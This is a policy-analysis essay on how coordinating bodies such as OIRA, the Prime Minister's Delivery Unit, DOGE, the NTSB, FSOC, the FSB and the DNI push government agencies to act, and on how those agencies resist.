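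The office had stronger powers that it did not use. Its officials could not recall ever turning down an agency's request to shift funds. They had never issued a "funds control notice", which can direct how an agency spends its drug money or stop it from spending on a particular project, though they thought that having the power made their requests more persuasive. They had also never moved money from one agency to another. That power, like the DNI's power to transfer money, comes with tight conditions, including the consent of both agencies. The officials said that even proposing such a transfer could damage the working relationships they relied on for everything else.

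Certification works badly when an agency's budget is not ready in time. The Pentagon normally settled its budget in late December, long after the office had to make its decision, so McCaffrey was judging a preliminary figure. Certification also covers only the budget request, and an agency can ask for the right amount and then spend it poorly. The current statute keeps the procedure, but when a programme serves both drug control and another purpose, the agency itself estimates the drug share, according to PolicyRisk. A generous estimate could make a budget look adequate without any extra money for drug control.

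### Reviewing rules before publication

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit inside OMB, reviews other agencies' draft regulations. President Reagan gave it this role by executive order in 1981. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force.

The procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* described it in 2011, applies to "significant" rules, such as those that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or interfere with another agency's plans. An agency sends OIRA the draft twice, before inviting public comment and again before issuing the final version. An OIRA desk officer checks the draft and its economic analysis, and consults OMB's budget staff, who must sign off. OIRA generally has 90 days to clear the rule, usually with changes, or return it with a letter explaining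 why. OIRA's published grounds for a return include poor analysis and conflict with the President's policies and priorities.

OIRA's power to return a rule is less than a veto, because the order does not let it approve or disapprove rules. An agency may legally publish a rule that OIRA has returned, but agencies very rarely do. They can appeal to the White House, but OIRA works for the President and alongside the officials who review their budgets.

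OIRA seldom returns rules to agencies. From 1994 through 2000 it reviewed more than 4,000 rules and sent back seven. Its heads in those years saw a return as a sign that collaboration had failed. John Graham, who took over in July 2001, called the return letter OIRA's "ultimate weapon" and used it 21 times in eight months. OIRA returned only seven more rules over the next six years or so, which its officials attributed to better submissions from agencies. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* shows no returns in more than 4,300 reviews from 2017 to January 2026.

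The number of rules that OIRA returns to agencies does not show how much influence the power to return them gives it, because an unused power may be either very strong or ineffective. The number of rules changed during review is only slightly more informative. OIRA cleared 88 percent of the rules it reviewed in 2024 "with change", but that label includes spelling corrections and changes that agencies made on their own initiative.

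GAO examined the files on 85 rules from health, safety and environmental agencies in 2001 and 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. OIRA returned seven for substantive reasons, prompted an agency to withdraw one, and led agencies to change the scope, impact, or estimated costs or benefits of the other 17. For example, the EPA removed manganese from a list of hazardous wastes at OIRA's suggestion. Another 20 rules were labelled "changed", although OIRA had proposed only minor edits or none.

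The true effect could be larger or smaller than 25 in 85. GAO looked only at rules that had been changed, returned or withdrawn, so the share among all rules was probably lower. But it could not count changes made in informal talks before an agency submitted its draft, and some agencies said they left out provisions they expected OIRA to dislike. Graham wanted agencies to approach OIRA early. He said those that waited until the last minute were "rolling the dice", and in 2002 he reported that more were coming early.

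The same informality makes the process hard to supervise. Companies or other regulated parties had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 rules, and in seven cases OIRA's advice resembled theirs. In one of these, the manganese change, industry had already made the argument to the EPA and lost. GAO could not tell whether the contacts had influenced OIRA, which is a good reason to require a reviewer to publish its meetings with outsiders from the start of the informal talks.

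Deadlines on the reviewer can also fail to protect an agency if the reviewer can get them reset. Agency officials told GAO that OIRA sometimes asked them to withdraw a rule and submit it again, which restarts the 90-day review period.

Until 2025 OIRA did not review the substance of rules from independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. The President could dismiss members of these agencies only for cause. President Trump ended the exemption from review in February with the executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), published in the Federal Register. The order left out the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but included its supervision of banks. OMB told the agencies to begin submitting rules by April 21, according to Orrick's *OMB issues guidance for implementing executive order on agency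 accountability* (2025). In May OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, Ballotpedia reports.

In addition to review, the order lets OMB adjust the release of an independent agency's money so that the agency cannot spend it on particular activities, as far as the law allows. Each agency must also create a White House liaison post, and its chair must consult regularly with White House policy staff.

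It also contained a clause preserving the authority that the law grants to an agency or its head. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *When is an Independent Agency Independent?* argued that the coercive parts therefore applied only to the chairs, not to the agencies themselves. On that reading, a commission whose majority disagreed with the White House still had room to resist.

The Supreme Court removed much of that room on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held, by six votes to three, that the President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and it overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection against such dismissal.

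The president can now settle disputes between most of these commissions and OIRA, and can fire the officials on the losing side. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, welcomed the change in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026), because the commissions' economic analysis had tended to be weaker than that of other agencies. But she also expects that policy may swing more sharply between administrations.

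### Targets and the Prime Minister's time

Britain relied on the prime minister's attention to move departments. Tony Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in 2001 and put Michael Barber, an education adviser, in charge. The government had hundreds of aims, but the unit worked on 17 priority targets in four departments, according to Civil Service World's *Special delivery*. The departments remained responsible for meeting them.

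Each department wrote a plan for each of its targets, and the unit checked that the plan was credible. The unit followed the data and sent the Prime Minister regular updates. Blair periodically held a "stocktake", a meeting with the minister, the department's top official and Barber's team to review progress on the targets. The Centre for Public Impact reports that Blair sometimes spent as much as half a day a week on these meetings.

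The Institute for Government, a London think tank, attributes the unit's success to the stocktakes. A minister who knows that the Prime Minister will look at the figures next month has a strong reason to deal with a problem this month. The unit could also give Blair an account of progress from outside the department, so a minister could not easily explain away bad numbers.

Emergency care shows what the routine could achieve. The target was for hospitals to treat emergency department patients and admit them or send them home within four hours. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent longer than that. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3 percent did, according to auditors' figures cited in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006).

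The Delivery Unit deserves only part of the credit. The health department published star ratings for hospitals, and managers of the worst performers could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, two British academics, named the approach "targets and terror". The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom the LSE quotes, had "no doubt" that it worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Barber's unit had no authority to give orders, but the department it was pushing had real power over hospital managers. A coordinator should expect less when the department it pushes lacks that power over its front line.

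Bevan and Hood also documented how organisations gamed the targets. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entering the building. Ambulance services had a target of reaching most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

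In a companion article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood explain that when an organisation reports meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell from the figures alone which of four things has happened. The organisation may be performing well overall, or it may have met the target and neglected everything the target doesn't measure. It may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, as with the patients in the ambulances, or it may have missed the target and hidden the failure in the data.

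The two also sorted indicators by reliability. A few, such as waiting times, work like dials and can be read directly. More of them, such as death rates, are "tin openers", which suggest where to look but raise false alarms and miss real problems. The largest group covered things with no usable data, including the clinical quality of much health care. Targets pull effort toward what the dials measure, so a coordinator who relies on targets should expect neglect of whatever has no usable data.

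Even so, at least part of the fall in waiting times, from 23 percent to about 5, was probably real, because it would have been hard to hide enough queuing ambulances to explain such a large drop. But someone other than the hospital and the department should have been checking the data, and Bevan and Hood doubted that the audit arrangements were adequate.

The unit became weaker as its remit widened. Barber left in 2005, and in 2007 the unit moved into the Treasury and took on targets that cut across departments. The Institute for Government found that this had mixed results. When several ministers share a target, the Prime Minister has no single minister to question about it.

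### People inside the agency

The fastest of these methods is to place the coordinator's own staff inside the agency and give them access to its systems. President Trump did this by executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, when he created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Despite its name, DOGE was a temporary unit in the President's executive office, built from an existing team of government technologists. The Jackpot's *Trump's Deregulatory Sweep* quotes its initial charge as "modernizing Federal technology and software". A month later, a second order required agencies to work with DOGE staff to review all their regulations.

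Two provisions of the founding order mattered more than the mission it gave DOGE. Agency heads had to set up a DOGE team of at least four people inside their agencies and give DOGE full access to unclassified records and computer systems. A February order on staffing then barred an agency from filling a career vacancy that its DOGE team leader thought should stay empty, unless the agency head decided otherwise.

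The agency head formally kept every decision, but posts now stayed vacant by default, and filling one meant overruling someone whom everybody assumed to have the President's backing. Access to an agency's payments and contracts had a similar effect, because a team that can see them does not have to wait for the agency to describe them.

The clearest result was at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. DOGE staff arrived within two weeks of the inauguration, and much of the agency's workforce soon lost access to its offices and systems. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was ending 83 percent of USAID's programmes, and in July the State Department took over what was left.

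The courts had to consider who had made these decisions. In February 2025 the government told a federal judge that Elon Musk, the businessman who was the public face of DOGE, was only an adviser with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". Two weeks later President Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. In March Judge Theodore Chuang ruled that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution in dismantling USAID, because Musk had exercised the powers of a senior officer without being appointed as one. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later, and one of its judges cited evidence that USAID's own officials had approved the decisions. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued.

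DOGE's lack of formal power was therefore also its legal defence. The government could argue that an adviser had only advised and that an official with the authority to decide had signed. This argument holds only if such an official really does sign, so a coordinator that places staff in agencies should make sure that the files show who decided what, and when. Placing staff in agencies also works only if agency heads are willing to cooperate or think they have no choice. If the President loses interest, the embedded staff are outsiders with little influence over the agency.

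### After a change of leader

Review of regulations has lasted longest, although it rests only on an executive order. Presidents of both parties have kept it since 1981, with adjustments. President Biden, for example, raised the threshold from $100 million to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump reversed that in 2025. One reason they keep it is that it is useful as soon as they take office. Agencies had withdrawn their rules in 71 of the 100 reviews that OIRA completed in January 2025, and in 67 of the 132 it completed in January 2021, the month of the previous handover. How hard OIRA pushes agencies varies between administrations. Under Clinton it described its relations with them as "collegial", and under George W. Bush it called itself a "gatekeeper".

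Certification has also survived, because Congress renewed the statute after letting it lapse. A new director inherits the calendar, the early copies of the budgets and the right to refuse certification. Whether the director is willing to use these powers to challenge the Secretary of Defense depends on the person.

Dunton (2017) reports in *New research* that David Cameron's government closed the Delivery Unit in 2010 and reversed course two years later, and that eight other units had closed around the world, with examples in Australia, Chile, Tanzania and Wales. When Boris Johnson revived the unit, the Institute for Government warned that it would succeed only if he was personally involved from the start. The Institute found in its study of such units that one that has lost its sponsor may be worse than none, because ministers go on believing that someone is watching their projects. Cameron's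 government kept the four-hour target that the Delivery Unit had pursued, but lowered the required share of patients from 98 to 95 percent.

DOGE faded while the same President was in office. Musk left at the end of May 2025, and by November the head of the government's personnel office was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized entity. The cuts at USAID remained. Even a short-lived team of embedded staff can make changes in a few months that a successor would need years to undo.

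A coordinator's lasting influence comes from paperwork that agencies must submit whoever is in charge. A coordinator who has a leader's full backing this year should probably use some of it to secure a permanent role in the budget calendar or the rule-making process.

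## Moving organisations through recommendations, reasoned replies and peer review

Some bodies have no role in anybody's budget or rule-making, and no leader who will hold meetings on their behalf, so they can only publish recommendations. An organisation can safely ignore a general appeal for better conduct, but ignoring a recommendation is riskier when it names the organisation, when the organisation must reply in writing by a set date, and when a legislature will read the reply.

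### From a finding to the legislature

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has the most developed version of this procedure.

1. The Board makes an independent finding. It investigates an accident and publishes the cause. It cannot order new rules, and Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* (2021) explains that this was deliberate, to keep investigations apart from the political trade-offs of regulation. A regulator that investigated the same crash would be judging its own rules.
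2. It addresses each recommendation to a named recipient, such as a regulator or a single railway.
3. The recipient gets a deadline. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must reply formally within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks everyone else to reply within 90 days too, or 30 if the matter is urgent.
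4. The public can read the recommendation and the reply.
5. The Board follows up. It keeps a recommendation open until it has judged the reply, so an evasive letter does not end the matter. It also publishes a "Most Wanted List" of the improvements it cares about most. In 2016 the Department of Transportation answered that year's list issue by issue.
6. The Board can take the matter to Congress. The Secretary has to report to the committees that oversee transport, and according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the Board must send the same committees its comments on that report within 90 days. If the report never arrives, the committees hear about that as well.

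A refusal does the Secretary little harm when it is signed, but it can do harm later if a similar accident happens and reporters, lawyers and congressional staff find the letter. An official who refuses is therefore betting that the accident will not happen again soon, or that the reasons will still look good if it does. This makes the duty to respond stronger for hazards that recur often and visibly than for rare ones, because the official will probably have left the job before a rare accident happens again.

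The duty itself also has to be enforced. In 2002 Congress passed a provision, now a note in the U.S. Code, requiring the Secretary and the heads of the pipeline safety offices to "fully comply" with it, which suggests that their replies had been late or incomplete.

### Fifty years of train control

In August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, after an engineer ignored an instruction to yield. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) reports four dead and 43 injured, though the Los Angeles Times reports five dead. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, consider "a form of automatic train control" at places where passenger trains have to meet.

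The modern system, positive train control, automatically stops a train that is about to hit another train, go too fast for the track, enter a section where people are working or run through a switch left in the wrong position. The Board asked for it for decades, but the regulator did not require it across the network, and most railways did not install it.

Cost was a serious reason for refusing. The first recommendation came at a bad time, since Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970. The railways were healthier later, but the system was still expensive, and Fortune (2023) puts the eventual bill at roughly $15 billion. But the Board counted 154 accidents from 1969 to 2019 that the system would have prevented. Board member Jennifer Homendy, quoted in Trains, gave the toll as 305 deaths and 6,883 injuries.

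If the system saves as many lives in its first fifty years as it would have saved in the previous fifty, installation works out at about $49 million for each death prevented. The Department of Transportation has recently valued a life at around $13 million in its own calculations. Counting injuries and wrecked trains would narrow the gap, while counting maintenance would widen it. The regulator had to make this calculation, but the Board did not because it only makes recommendations. The long delay therefore wasn't simply due to officials ignoring good advice.

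On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, ran past a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. A rail safety bill was already moving through Congress, and five weeks after the crash the President signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act. According to an NTSB text reposted on the blog Metroforensics (2018), the act required railways to install positive train control by December 31, 2015, on lines with regular passenger services and lines that carry materials toxic to inhale.

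From then on the Board was defending a legal deadline, which strengthened its position, but it still could not enforce anything. In *Off track on safer trains* (Los Angeles Times, 2013), a Board member insisted that the railways meet the deadline. In October 2015 Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a curve far too fast near DuPont, Washington, on a line where the system was not yet working, and three passengers died. The railways met the last deadline on December 31, 2020, and two weeks later the Board announced that it would close its remaining key recommendations on the subject, to Metra, Canadian National and CSX (NTSB, 2021).

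Congress passed the law 39 years after the Darien crash, and it took another 12 years to get the system working. The Board cannot claim to have persuaded the regulator, but it had spent decades describing the remedy and listing the crashes that the remedy would have prevented, so Congress knew exactly what to require in 2008. Without that record, Congress might have settled for banning engineers from using mobile phones, since the Chatsworth engineer had been sending text messages.

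### Money market funds

The second case moved much faster, and the recipient was an internally divided regulator. A money market fund takes cash from companies and households, lends it out for short periods and normally lets investors withdraw at a fixed price of one dollar a share. The fixed price is convenient, but it rewards investors for leaving first if the fund makes a loss, because they still get a full dollar while those who remain bear the loss.

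In September 2008 one large fund that held debt of the failed bank Lehman Brothers could no longer pay investors a full dollar per share. Investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of similar funds within a week, until the government guaranteed them. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tightened the rules on what the funds could hold in 2010 but left the fixed share price alone. In August 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, announced that a majority of the commissioners (three of five) would not support further reforms drafted by the agency's staff, according to Troutman Pepper's *FSOC Recommends and Seeks Comment on Money Market Mutual Fund Reform*.

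The Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, then turned to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Congress had created the Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to watch for risks to the whole financial system. The heads of the federal financial regulators sit on it, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. Under section 120 of the act, the Council can recommend stricter standards to a regulator. The regulator must then adopt them, adopt similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The Council must also report the outcome to Congress.

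On November 13, 2012, the Council voted unanimously to propose recommendations under section 120, which nobody had used before, and gave the public 60 days to comment. Schapiro sat on the Council, so she was voting to put pressure on her own commission. FSOC's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012) offered alternatives. If the Council had made the proposal final, the SEC would have had to act on at least one of them or explain why not, as JD Supra (2012) reported.

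- Funds could give up the fixed price and let the value of a share float with the value of what the fund held.
- They could keep the fixed price but build up a small reserve against losses, and hold back part of a large investor's money for a while after a withdrawal. Schwartz (2012), in *FSOC Pulls Rank and Issues Its Own Money Fund Reform Proposals*, calls this held-back part the "minimum balance at risk". It removes most of the advantage of leaving first.
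- They could keep the fixed price with a larger reserve, possibly combined with other safeguards.

The industry preferred to let funds charge fees on withdrawals, or suspend them, in times of stress. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) read the Council's proposal as in effect rejecting those ideas. The Investment Company Institute (2013), which represents the funds, disputed the Council's right to use section 120 in this way, and lawyers for the fund manager Federated Investors (2013) called that use arbitrary. Even before the vote, lawyers at Reed Smith had doubted that Geithner's route would achieve anything (*FSOC and Money Market Fund Reform*, 2012).

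The Council had indicated that it would hold back if the SEC acted on its own, and it never issued a final recommendation. The SEC unanimously proposed its own rule in June 2013 and adopted the final version in July 2014 by three votes to two. The rule applied one of the Council's options, a floating share price, only to funds that lend to companies and banks and serve institutional investors. It also included the measures the industry had preferred, which let fund boards charge fees and suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days when a fund ran short of liquid assets.

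The timing fits the view that the Council caused this. The commission was stuck in August 2012, faced a public proposal from the Council in November and voted unanimously in June 2013. The commissioners could write their own rule, or they could wait for the Council's and then explain to Congress why they disagreed with every other financial regulator. Two of the three commissioners who had declined in 2012, Luis Aguilar and Daniel Gallagher, voted for the rule in 2014.

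But other things changed in those months. The three reluctant commissioners had wanted more evidence on how the 2010 reforms were working, and the SEC's economists delivered a study at the end of November 2012. Schapiro left in December, and Mary Jo White took over as chair in April 2013. The commissioners said the study mattered to them, though no official is likely to admit giving way to a threat. The Council probably got the rule made sooner by keeping the issue under discussion when the SEC's chair had given up on it. It had less influence on the rule's content. A fair test would need a similar deadlock in which the Council did not intervene, and there isn't one.

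The compromise did not last. When investors fled these funds again in March 2020, the possibility of suspended withdrawals seems to have encouraged some of them to leave sooner, and in 2023 the SEC abolished the funds' power to suspend them. A recommending body that gets a rule by threatening to act should expect the recipient to decide what the rule contains, including measures the body had passed over.

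### Peer review among countries

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no Congress to appeal to, and its decisions "shall not be binding", in the words of FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025). Members do accept an obligation to undergo peer reviews, as FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* explains. Officials from other member countries examine whether a government has done what it agreed to do, and the FSB publishes the result. Some reviews cover one country and others compare all the members on one subject. (The nuclear industry's INPO applies a similar idea to firms.)

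The FSB's most recent comparison of jurisdictions covers public backstops, meaning temporary public funding that the authorities have arranged in advance for the failure of a large bank. The authorities may need to keep the bank's payments and lending going while they sell it or wind it down, and that takes cash that no private lender will supply. FSB standards therefore call for a backstop. The FSB published the review's terms of reference on February 23, 2026, and the results on October 9. *डूबते बैंकों को बचाने की व्यवस्था कैसी?*, in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists the grades of all 19 jurisdictions.

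| Grade | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, Hong Kong |
| Largely compliant | Canada, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Singapore |
| Materially non-compliant | Australia, Brazil, China, European Union, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Non-compliant | India, Argentina |

Fewer than half had funding that was clearly defined, large enough and quick to deploy, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding for failing*. The reviewers did not go easy on each other. The European banking union, which includes Spain, received the second-lowest grade even though the review's chair, Soledad Núñez, is deputy governor of the Bank of Spain.

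The European banking union and Turkey received the same grade despite very different results. *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that the union got top marks for protecting taxpayers and for the conditions it attaches to help, while Turkey failed on every point. The union's weakness is the size of its common bank rescue fund, which holds about €81 billion and has no arrangement in place for drawing on public money beyond that. A separate European fund was supposed to lend the rescue fund up to €68 billion more, but every euro country has to ratify the change and Italy never has.

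The reviewers counted only what was already law, which stops governments from earning credit for agreements they have not carried out. But this meant the whole banking union received the grade for Italy's refusal, and a published grade shared by a group of countries puts little pressure on any one parliament. According to Realtid, the other euro governments gave up pressing Rome in May, ahead of an Italian election.

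Argentina's central bank rejected its grade, arguing that its banks hold more capital than the international average and meet the liquidity standards. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the question, which was whether public money would be available if a bank failed anyway. The FSB can point this out, but it can't make Argentina answer.

The wider record is similar. A year earlier the FSB had reviewed how countries were applying its 2023 rules for crypto-assets. Of 28 jurisdictions, 11 had finished a framework covering financial stability risks, 8 were consulting on or completing one, 3 had partial rules and 6 were still at an early stage, according to Payment Expert's *FSB warns ‘global’ crypto oversight is still local* (2025). The FSB (2025) acknowledged that rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, were further behind. Crane Data noted that the FSB's 2024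 review of money market funds also found uneven implementation, so the FSB's members have been divided over these funds, as the SEC was.

Bank capital standards have done better. The Basel Committee, which sets them, has no legal authority over anyone either. Its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75 percent of committee members had applied the last parts of its post-2008 reforms or would do so shortly. Countries agreed to those parts in December 2017 and had planned to apply them from 2022. Whether 75 percent after more than eight years is a good result depends on the alternative, which for most of these countries was probably weaker and less compatible national rules.

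The FSB has recently examined why its members fall short, through a review of its monitoring led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair. South Africa requested the review while it chaired the G20 group of major economies. In interim findings in October 2025, the FSB (2025) reported that members had not fully achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation". The second report, in October 2026, mostly attributed the shortfall to national circumstances, such as law, market structure and the capacity to make policy. Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Reuters story, adds that the FSB's own process sometimes took too little notice of those circumstances and made its recommendations needlessly hard to apply.

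The other members of Quarles's team were serving members of the FSB's governing body, so it is unsurprising that the report identified national circumstances as the main cause. Its criticism of the FSB's own drafting is more convincing because it was less comfortable for them to make. The report proposed that for new risks the FSB should normally start with broad principles and add detail as understanding improves. This makes it easier for countries to comply but harder for reviewers to tell whether they have. Reviewers would have struggled to give 19 governments four different grades against a broad principle.

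### Who reads the reply

None of the three bodies changed anything just by publishing sound recommendations. The NTSB needed Congress, the Council relied on the SEC's wish to write its own rule, and the FSB depends on parliaments that may not be paying attention. Publication helped when it brought a specific refusal to the attention of someone who could overrule the refuser or take over the job. Section 120 did this best, because the SEC's commissioners had to deal with fellow regulators, a cabinet secretary and Congress within months, while a grade for the European banking union does it badly.

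The three also differed in what they asked for. The Board could name one device and count the crashes it would have prevented. The Council offered several options, which let the SEC choose one without appearing to give in. The FSB's members agree on standards in general terms and then have to turn them into 19 or more sets of national law, and each parliament can delay for its own reasons.

### Does publicity work only after a disaster?

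James Hall, a former NTSB chairman, said at the Board's event on positive train control that it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to get Congress to act, Trains reported. The other two cases seem to support him. The Council exists because of the 2008 crisis, and the bank failures of 2023 prompted the FSB's review of backstops. On this view, a recommending body can do little until people die or banks collapse, and a government that wants to prevent the first disaster needs a regulator with binding powers.

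A disaster was not enough on its own, though. Credit Suisse, one of the two largest Swiss banks, collapsed in March 2023, and the state arranged a takeover in which the Swiss central bank supplied 168 billion francs. The government sent parliament a draft law for a permanent backstop, as the FSB noted in its 2024 review of Switzerland, but Amar Ujala reported that the law was still pending in October 2026. Switzerland had suffered the kind of event the standard addresses and had a bill ready, yet it still got the second-lowest grade. Train control followed the same pattern over a longer period. More than a hundred preventable crashes happened before Chatsworth, and Congress did not mandate train control after any of them.

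A new disaster was not always necessary. When the Council voted in November 2012, four years had passed since the run on money market funds, and the SEC had already dropped the subject. The SEC later acted without another run, though the memory of 2008 and the powers the Council already had still mattered.

Published accounts also tend to cover the long fights, because a recipient who quietly adopts a recommendation makes no news. Recipients do sometimes publicize their own compliance. In *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012), the Department of Transportation said it had completed more NTSB recommendations in 2010 than in the previous five years. The department probably wanted to make some of those changes anyway, which is one reason acceptance rates are hard to interpret.

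Whether a recipient accepts a recommendation probably depends more on its cost than on whether there has been a disaster. Recipients will often accept a cheap change to a manual or a reporting form because refusing is more trouble. A change that costs an industry billions, or needs a vote in parliament, usually requires either an event that alarms the public or somebody with the power to impose it. The objection is therefore about right for expensive measures and too strong for the rest.

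A body that recommends expensive measures can still prepare for a disaster that creates demand for them. The NTSB had a specific remedy, a named regulator and a list of past crashes ready when Congress wanted to act, and it kept pressing for the deadline after most people had lost interest. Such preparation helps least where the first disaster would be intolerable, because it can only help prevent later ones.

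## How agencies resist, and what a coordinating body can do about it

An agency that refuses a recommendation in writing leaves a record that others can use against it. US intelligence agencies rarely refused the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) this way. They usually accepted a reform in principle, then complied only on paper, bargained it down or waited for the person who wanted it to leave.

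Much of the evidence comes from Neary, who ran strategy in the DNI's office when his article appeared in 2010. The Congressional Research Service mentioned the view that he was writing as a frustrated official, but it thought all the criticisms of the office had some merit. Participants from both sides have since confirmed parts of his account. Many of them wrote for a 2024 special issue of the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence, whose editors admitted that no critics of the 2004 act had contributed. However, two former CIA officials gave it a frank interview.

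### Relabelling

Since 1986, US military officers have generally needed a posting outside their own service to become generals or admirals. The 2004 act directed the DNI to copy this "joint duty" rule for civilians, so that people would have to work in a second intelligence agency before reaching the senior ranks of their own. A voluntary version had existed since 2000. In *Creating a True Culture of Collaboration Through Civilian Joint Duty*, Hayden, McConnell and colleagues (2024), who include the founders of the new programme, write that the voluntary version failed because no promotion depended on it.

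McConnell, the second DNI, issued the directive in May 2007. His staff and the agencies then met to agree on which jobs counted. The staff wanted to give credit only for real moves, while each agency wanted to count as many of its own jobs as possible. One senior official called these meetings the "worst bureaucratic knife fights" in 30 years of federal service.

The agencies benefited from them. Neary found that the CIA, the NSA and the NGA each had more than 500 internal posts that qualified their holders for promotion. Some people who had previously held those posts also qualified, and the CIA alone ended up with more than 1,400 qualified officers. Neary pointed out that if those jobs had changed how people worked, nobody would have needed a joint-duty programme.

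Michael Morell, who promoted joint duty inside the CIA and later became its deputy director, told Gartin (2024), in *In Their Own Words*, that the CIA had won joint duty credit for every chief of station (the officer who runs a CIA office abroad) and for everyone who briefed the President. He admitted that some of the claims for credit were "a bit of a stretch", and explained that a rule tying promotion to outside postings only works if there are enough postings. Andrew Makridis, a former chief operating officer of the CIA, added that some of the real outside postings achieved little either. He said too many mid-level officers were competing for too few substantial jobs, and the programme became a "box-checking exercise".

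Relabelling was therefore partly a response to a rule that required more postings than existed. It also made the DNI's main measure useless, because an officer who had never left their own agency counted the same as one who had spent two years at another.

### Dilution

The DNI's deputy for analysis set up a month-long course, Analysis 101, where new analysts from different agencies learned common methods and got to know each other. Early feedback was good, so the deputy tried to make the course compulsory. Some agencies responded by trying to abolish it. The compromise cut the course to two weeks and kept it optional, and the CIA stopped taking part.

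Agencies can also accept a new tool without changing the procedures around it. A-Space, an online workspace where analysts from different agencies could develop ideas together, made *Time* magazine's list of the 50 best innovations of 2008. But Neary reported that no agency recognised discussions there as official coordination, so analysts still had to put their work through their own agency's approval process.

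### Starving the coordinator of information

McConnell's coordination centre for collection had to gather its data by hand, and it had no live feed of what the agencies were collecting and no round-the-clock staff. It sent its guidance through an interagency board that had already been coordinating collection for 16 years. The DNI's collection staff also wrote in-depth strategies for the hardest targets, but the first took almost a year and they could produce only one or two a year.

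Neary does not show that anyone deliberately kept information from the centre. Some of the problem was technical and affected the agencies too. After a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit in December 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that fragmented databases had made it hard for a CIA division to find more intelligence about him.

Whether an agency fails to share information because of reluctance or bad computer systems, the effect on a coordinator is much the same. Staff who must request each item get answers only to the questions they think to ask, and they cannot easily check those answers. Neary once received an official reply from an agency that later refused to confirm or deny that its leaders stood behind the reply.

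### Going over the coordinator's head

The CIA's chief of station was traditionally the senior American intelligence officer in each foreign country, which gave the CIA much of its standing. On May 19, 2009, Dennis Blair, who had become Director of National Intelligence (DNI) that January, issued a directive claiming the right to appoint officers from other agencies as his representatives abroad. The next day CIA Director Leon Panetta, who had told the Senate three months earlier that the DNI was his boss, cabled his staff to ignore the directive until the National Security Council had settled the matter. HeraldNet's *Dueling spy chiefs* reports that Panetta thought the White House was still reviewing the question.

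It is unclear who was legally right. Government Executive's *Paper Chief?* (2009) stated that Blair's office had the statutory authority to pick the representatives. But the 2004 act authorised the DNI to oversee the coordination of relations with foreign intelligence services and gave the CIA's director the same job, under the DNI. *Leadership Reflections on the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (Hayden, McConnell and colleagues, 2024) says the act never defined what direction from the DNI would mean here. Current and former CIA officials also warned that Blair's plan could create competing chains of command inside embassies (Washington Examiner, *White House referees battle among U.S. spy agencies*, 2009).

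James Jones, the national security adviser, mediated for months, and Vice President Joe Biden also intervened. In November the White House sided with the CIA, a decision CBS News called a "high-profile loss to a subordinate agency". In his memo, Jones went beyond restoring the tradition and said the posts would always go to the CIA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House brokers intelligence dispute* (2009). Time reported that Blair also failed to win a place in the chain of command for covert action, so the CIA kept its direct line to the White House.

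Blair called the press accounts "incomplete and in places incorrect" and retreated to claiming a right to review CIA missions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA spy missions will be reviewed*. A later version of his directive still allowed for DNI representatives at embassies and military organisations, but the Federation of American Scientists noted that the CIA had reportedly won the disputed point.

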